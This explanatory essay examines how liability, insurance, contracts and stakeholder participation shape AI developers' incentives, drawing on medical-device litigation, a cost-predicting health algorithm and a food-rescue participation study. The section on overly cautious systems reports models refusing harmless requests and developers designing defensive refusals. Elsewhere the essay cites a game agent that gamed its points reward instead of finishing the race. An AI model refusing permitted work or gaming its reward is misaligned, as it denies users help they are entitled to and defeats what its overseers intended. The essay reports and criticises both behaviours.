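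Suppliers concluded that selling materials for any implant was risky, and several withdrew from the market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by domestic firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' polymer research showed no significant decline, since implants were only a small part of their business.

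Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost patients and firms at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability unless they had helped to design or make the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI. A large developer might earn little from the start-ups that build medical products on its model, and could decide to ban medical uses rather than risk a huge claim if a product fails. But DuPont supplied a raw material for implants it didn't design, whereas an AI developer largely determines how often its model produces a made-up drug dose. Exempting AI developers as Congress exempted DuPont would remove an incentive that could make the products safer.

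Lawsuits against the maker of a product seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and counted 37 mass lawsuits covering 215,483 individual cases. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the sued firm was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of the same type. For other firms selling that type of product, the drop was about half as large.

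New products of other types showed no such decline, and the firms didn't file fewer patents. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuit ended. Products introduced during and after a lawsuit had fewer reported problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo warn that they don't know how many people used each device, so fewer reports could partly reflect fewer sales. But the firms also devoted a larger share of their patents to safety during the lawsuits, which suggests the improvement is at least partly real.

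Liability on doctors can also influence what developers build. In an earlier study, published in 2017, the same pair found that device patenting fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, and manufacturers respond. De Chiara and colleagues found that operator liability gives the developer no reason to invest, but their finding depends on buyers being unable to see quality. A surgeon can read the trials of a heart valve or ask colleagues who have used it for years, while few buyers know that much about a recently updated AI model.

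### What weakens the incentive

Victims often don't know that AI harmed them, or can't prove it. In the example with the early tool, a fully liable developer spends 2 to avoid paying for 6 units of harm. If only one victim in four collects, the improvement saves the developer 1.5, which is less than the 2 it spends. The developer will improve the tool only if it has to pay for at least a third of the harm. Under the rule that also requires a review, that share rises to two thirds, because the operator's review has already removed half of the harm the developer would pay for. This rule does best in theory, but it is more sensitive to weak enforcement.

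Punitive damages can correct for victims who never sue. If one victim in four collects, making the developer pay that victim four times the loss would restore its incentive to improve the system. But the jury would have to know roughly how many other victims there were, and it seldom does.

Public information strongly affects who sues. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device report many problems in an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. In Galasso and Luo's data, lawsuits were more common when there were more public reports, but hidden reports didn't make a lawsuit more likely. AI incidents could easily go unnoticed in the same way.

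Disclaimers shift the cost back to the buyer. If the developer in the example is liable but its contract makes the operator reimburse it, the result is the same as under operator liability. The operator reviews, the developer doesn't improve the tool, and the total stays at 6. De Chiara and colleagues note that many countries stop companies from using contracts to escape product liability, but hold-harmless clauses like those in hospital software contracts can still shift the cost between businesses.

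Some firms are also "judgment-proof", meaning they are too small to pay for the harm they might do. Suppose a start-up is worth $2 million, and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A safety measure that costs $300,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $500,000 of harm a year on average. But the start-up can never lose more than its $2 million, so the measure is worth only $10,000 a year to it. When Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants injured patients, many of them sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon used in the implants.

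If the operator can't pay the full damages, the law can make the manufacturer pay the rest. De Chiara and colleagues credit this idea to a 2005 paper by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier. This rule would suit a case where a freelancer uses an AI agent to manage a client's accounts, since the freelancer couldn't repay a large loss and the developer probably could.

### What insurance and contracts can add

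Lawmakers could require the start-up to carry $100 million of liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that whether this makes the product safer depends on whether the insurer can verify the safety measure. If it can, adopting the measure would lower the yearly premium by about $500,000, leaving the start-up $200,000 better off. Otherwise, the premium would be the same with or without the measure. The start-up would then have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for everything and the start-up's own $2 million would be safe.

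A $1 million deductible on each claim would barely help, since avoiding that payment is worth only $5,000 a year to the start-up. Insurance has another benefit even when the insurer knows little about the product, because a start-up that must pay a premium of about $1 million a year will launch only if the product earns more than the likely cost of the harm it does.

The law could instead require such firms to own enough assets to pay for the harm themselves. Shavell warns that this may keep out small firms whose products would be worth having. Only a handful of AI companies could show they had $100 million to spare for each risky product, so the rule would also protect the largest ones from competition.

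Insurers of AI therefore need ways to measure quality. They could ask for a silent trial before they cover a hospital's sepsis model, and test the model again after each update. An insurer that covers many hospitals might also notice a fault that each hospital has seen only once. It could check a sample of operators' reviews during the year and learn more about their care than a court could from a log after an accident. If insurers can't access the model or records of its mistakes, a regulator would do better to require the safety measure directly.

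A contract can give the developer a reason to improve the system even when the buyer can't see its quality directly. In the example with the early tool, a liable operator could offer 2.5 extra for a tool that passes an independent test confirming the improvement. The developer would earn 0.5 more than the improvement costs, and the operator's total cost would fall from 6 to 5.5. Both precautions would then happen without any change in the law, as long as the test was cheap. A hospital could similarly withhold part of the price until the model had detected an agreed share of sepsis cases among the hospital's patients.

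A developer can also volunteer to pay for mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues interpret Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims against its customers as a commitment that gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement and customers a reason to believe that it will. Such a promise would be expensive for a developer that knows its product is poor, so a buyer can learn something from whether a developer makes one.

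Rural hospitals that are too small to change a vendor's standard contract could negotiate together and share the cost of one independent test.

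## Do stronger incentives make systems serve what users want?

Liability, insurance and contracts can give a developer a reason to make fewer errors, but somebody first has to define an error. A hospital might withhold part of the price until a sepsis model has detected an agreed share of cases, but it must then define a case. If it defines cases by billing codes, the vendor has a reason to get better at predicting billing codes. A strong incentive can therefore reduce errors on the developer's measure without making that measure match what users care about.

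### A health algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and nurses' time. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

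The algorithm predicted a patient's medical costs in the following year as a stand-in for need. It did not use race as an input, and measured by cost, it treated Black and white patients about equally. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate prediction of Black patients' costs therefore understated their illness.

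Moving the cut-off would not have fixed this. Suppose a white patient with three chronic conditions will probably cost $12,000 next year, and a Black patient with four will probably cost $11,000. Any cut-off that admits the sicker patient also admits the healthier one, and a cut-off between $11,000 and $12,000 admits only the healthier one. A lower cut-off would admit more patients of both races, but still in the wrong order, and the programme has few places. A lower cut-off for Black patients alone would narrow the gap between the groups but wouldn't help a white patient whose costs are low because she can't get to a clinic.

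Changing the target variable worked better. The researchers trained new models the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
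| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model that was best at finding costs was the worst at finding illness. A developer with a larger reward for predicting costs would have had more reason to choose it. (The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until those at the margin were equally ill. None of the retrained models came close to it.)

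Doctors did little to correct the underrepresentation of Black patients, who made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been selected.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later reached a similar result with a different statistical test. The difference between Black and white high-risk patients disappeared once chronic conditions replaced costs.

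The manufacturer had chosen an industry-standard target and began changing it after seeing the evidence, without a lawsuit. Liability might never have produced that evidence, because patients who aren't offered a place seldom learn that a score was the reason.

When a model is trained to predict the wrong target, adding data can make it worse at predicting what matters. For example, someone who lives far from a clinic may cost less to treat for the same illness, so including distance could improve a model's predictions of cost but worsen its predictions of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this choice of inputs in the same programme.

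### When rewards draw effort away from what nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a stronger incentive can make the overall result worse. They consider an employer who pays for work with several parts but can measure only some of them. If schools pay teachers by test scores, for example, teachers may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, so a higher reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. The best contract can then be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

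Suppose a vendor has ten engineers working on a sepsis tool. Five work on catching more cases, which a court can measure. The other five work on making the alerts clear enough for a tired nurse to act on, and nobody measures that. Neither kind of work is much use without the other, so let the tool's value to patients be the product of the two numbers, 25. A new rule then makes the vendor liable for missed cases, so the vendor moves three engineers from alerts to detection. The tool misses fewer cases, but its value to patients falls to 8 × 2, or 16. The rule could still help if it made the vendor hire more people, but with only two engineers on alerts, the vendor would need at least 13 on detection to make patients better off than they were at the start.

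Excusing vendors from liability for missed sepsis would be a poor remedy, because the misses harm patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A hospital could apply this by having its own nurses test the alerts and approve the target variable, while the vendor is accountable for the error rate.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the same result to AI systems themselves. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but can hardly measure whether it lets other drivers merge. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall.

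Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compare the objective that a developer gives an AI system with a contract. Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court fill it. AI objectives have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled to collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such faults "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

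People usually cope with gaps in their contracts. A worker paid only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. The care management algorithm had a similar gap, since it was trained to predict costs and nothing in its objective specified that costs mattered only as a sign of illness.

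An AI product involves two incomplete agreements of this kind. The law and the purchase contract determine what the developer will have to pay for, and the developer's objective determines what the model is optimized for. Liability directly changes only the first agreement. A broad legal standard, such as the safety that people are entitled to expect, lets courts fill gaps, so a developer has some reason to look for gaps in its own objective. A fixed numerical target is easier to plan for, but it gives the developer a reason to stop looking once the system meets it.

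### Systems that are too cautious

A developer can reduce its liability by improving a system or by making it do less. Defensive design means building a system to warn, refuse or refer more often than its users would want, because the users bear the burden. It resembles doctors ordering needless tests for fear of a lawsuit.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines. A harmful answer does 99 units of harm, and the developer pays for all of it. When the assistant refuses needlessly, the user loses 11 units and the developer loses only 1, from annoyed subscribers. By the cost-based formula, users would want a refusal when the chance of harm exceeds 10%, while the developer would want one above 1%. For 1,000 questions with an average risk of 4%, answering them all would do 3,960 units of harm. If the assistant refused them all, the developer would lose 960 units and the users 10,560.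 The developer therefore chooses refusal, although users lose far more than the harm it prevents. Full liability for harm would have corrected the sepsis vendor's cut-off, but it causes the problem here because the developer is liable for harmful answers and not for needless refusals.

Language models do refuse too often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. According to *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), most models do so markedly after such training. Among the earlier methods the second paper compares, one blocked many harmful requests but also many harmless ones, and another refused fewer harmless requests but gave limited protection.

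These studies do not examine liability, so they can't show that developers are protecting themselves. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) points to a technical cause of needless refusals. When developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, it also learns to react to innocent features of those requests, so it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The paper's training method gave a better balance between resisting misuse and answering ordinary questions, which suggests that some refusals are faults that benefit nobody.

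A developer that suffers little from these faults has less reason to correct them, although customers who can switch to a rival provide some pressure. Tests can also make the faults look smaller than they are. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones looks good on a test with similar numbers of each. But if only one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, the model refuses more than 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. Developers could publish an estimate of wrongful refusals in ordinary use alongside the number of harmful answers their models gave, and large customers could write both figures into their contracts.

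### Five ways to allocate the decision

Each way of dividing the choice of threshold from accountability for the result has its own weakness.

| Arrangement | What the setter knows | What the setter stands to lose | Whose goals may go missing | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sets and answers | The model and its failures across many customers, but little about local conditions | Damages and sales | People who suffer from refusals and needless warnings, or never learn that a system harmed them | The developer approves the product only for easy cases |
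| Developer sets, operator answers | The same | Mainly reputation | Operators and affected people | The developer adds disclaimers and approval prompts instead of improving the system |
| Deployer sets and answers, with full test data | Its own patients or customers, its staff and its costs | Damages, fines and revenue | Outsiders, such as refused loan applicants | The developer selects flattering tests, or the deployer favours whatever its regulator measures |
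| Public body sets, developer answers | What companies and other respondents submit | Political standing | Groups that don't respond to consultations | Companies lobby for an easy test or build systems to pass it |
| Users or affected people help set | What each mistake costs them, but little about the model | Their own health, money or safety | People whom nobody invited | The organiser picks the participants, the questions and the voting weights |

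Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from contract economics that helps in choosing between these arrangements. When a contract can't cover everything, authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the value the parties create together. For the diabetic eye test, that is the developer, since almost everything depends on its software. For a sepsis alert, it is more often the hospital, which decides how many nurses can respond.

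The result does not account for people outside the contract. Pedestrians have no agreement with a carmaker, which is a good reason for a public body to set the standard, as Britain has done for self-driving cars.

The hardest arrangement to defend is one where the developer sets the acceptance threshold but the operator is held responsible for the results. The developer loses little if the threshold is badly chosen, and the operator, who bears the loss, cannot change it.

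Letting the deployer decide works only if the deployer has enough information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to make the decision one wants. A hospital that is allowed to change a cut-off but doesn't know the miss rate at any other cut-off has only formal authority. Besides miss rates, it needs error rates for different groups of patients and a precise definition of the target variable. It can then compare the scores with its own records of illness, which is how the researchers discovered the fault in the care management algorithm.

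But the same economists found that agents have less reason to gather information when they expect a well-informed superior to overrule them. Similarly, a vendor that expects hospitals to replace its default cut-off may put less work into choosing it, which would hurt the small hospitals that keep it.

### When affected people help to choose

In the most detailed trial of participation, the people involved chose an objective rather than a cut-off. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that shared the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

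The researchers recruited 23 participants from among staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation, based on factors such as distance, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. The researchers used these answers to train a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 10 of the 15 who later compared their rules with the trained model preferred the model.

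For each donation, each model ranks all the possible recipients. If there are 100, a model gives its first choice 99 points, its second 98 and its last 0. The system adds up the points and shows the top twelve to an employee, who decides. The votes were unequal, and the three staff members together held 46% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Inequality fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the algorithm, on a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

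These results are impressive, but they come from a simulation, and drivers or recipients might have turned down some of the matches. The researchers also compared the algorithm only with the staff's choices and with random ones. An algorithm the charity designed alone might have done as well, since part of the old inequality came from busy staff choosing recipients they remembered.

Participation did reveal that staff had misjudged what volunteers wanted. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. A developer guessing at volunteers' goals would probably have made the same mistake.

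Low participation is the most obvious objection. Of the 23 participants, eight could not finish the individual sessions and all but one were white. The people who ate the food did not take part, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results may also tire people out. Giving everyone a setting is no substitute for consultation, since hardly anyone on Nextdoor used the switch for hidden comments.

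Participants' goals can also conflict. Travel time and the last delivery had much more weight in the staff's models than in the other groups' models, and the final top twelve often contained no group's first choice. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that any collective objective will differ from what some people value. Voting produces a decision, but the conflict remains, and somebody has to decide how many votes each group gets.

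None of the participants had a background in programming, but they built models that they felt represented their views. This may ease doubts about whether ordinary people can judge the trade-offs. However, the form of the question affected their answers. One employee prioritized poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared particular cases.

A hospital that wanted patients' views on a sepsis cut-off would face the same problem, though it wouldn't need to explain the statistics. It could show a panel of patients how many cases each cut-off would miss and how many false alarms it would cause, then ask them about individual patients. If the two methods gave very different answers, the hospital would know it hadn't yet learned what the patients wanted.

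Companies may also use consultation to make their own choices look legitimate, which critics call "participation-washing". Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, mostly from English- and German-language sources. People took part in defining the problem in 85 of them, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. Early participation is valuable if it influences the target variable, but a developer can hold workshops about the problem and then choose the target alone. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that practice varied widely, with no shared principles and little accountability. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that combine models from many contributors, but even these systems were assembled and run centrally by the paper's own researchers.

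Companies also have an advantage in public consultations because they can pay people to respond, while other groups may stay silent, as disability groups did in Britain's call for evidence on self-driving cars.

Mushkani proposes documenting at least who took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence and how their input affected those decisions. For a sepsis cut-off, a hospital could publish the number of false alarms its patient panel would accept to avoid one missed case, the number implied by its chosen cut-off, and its reasons for any difference.
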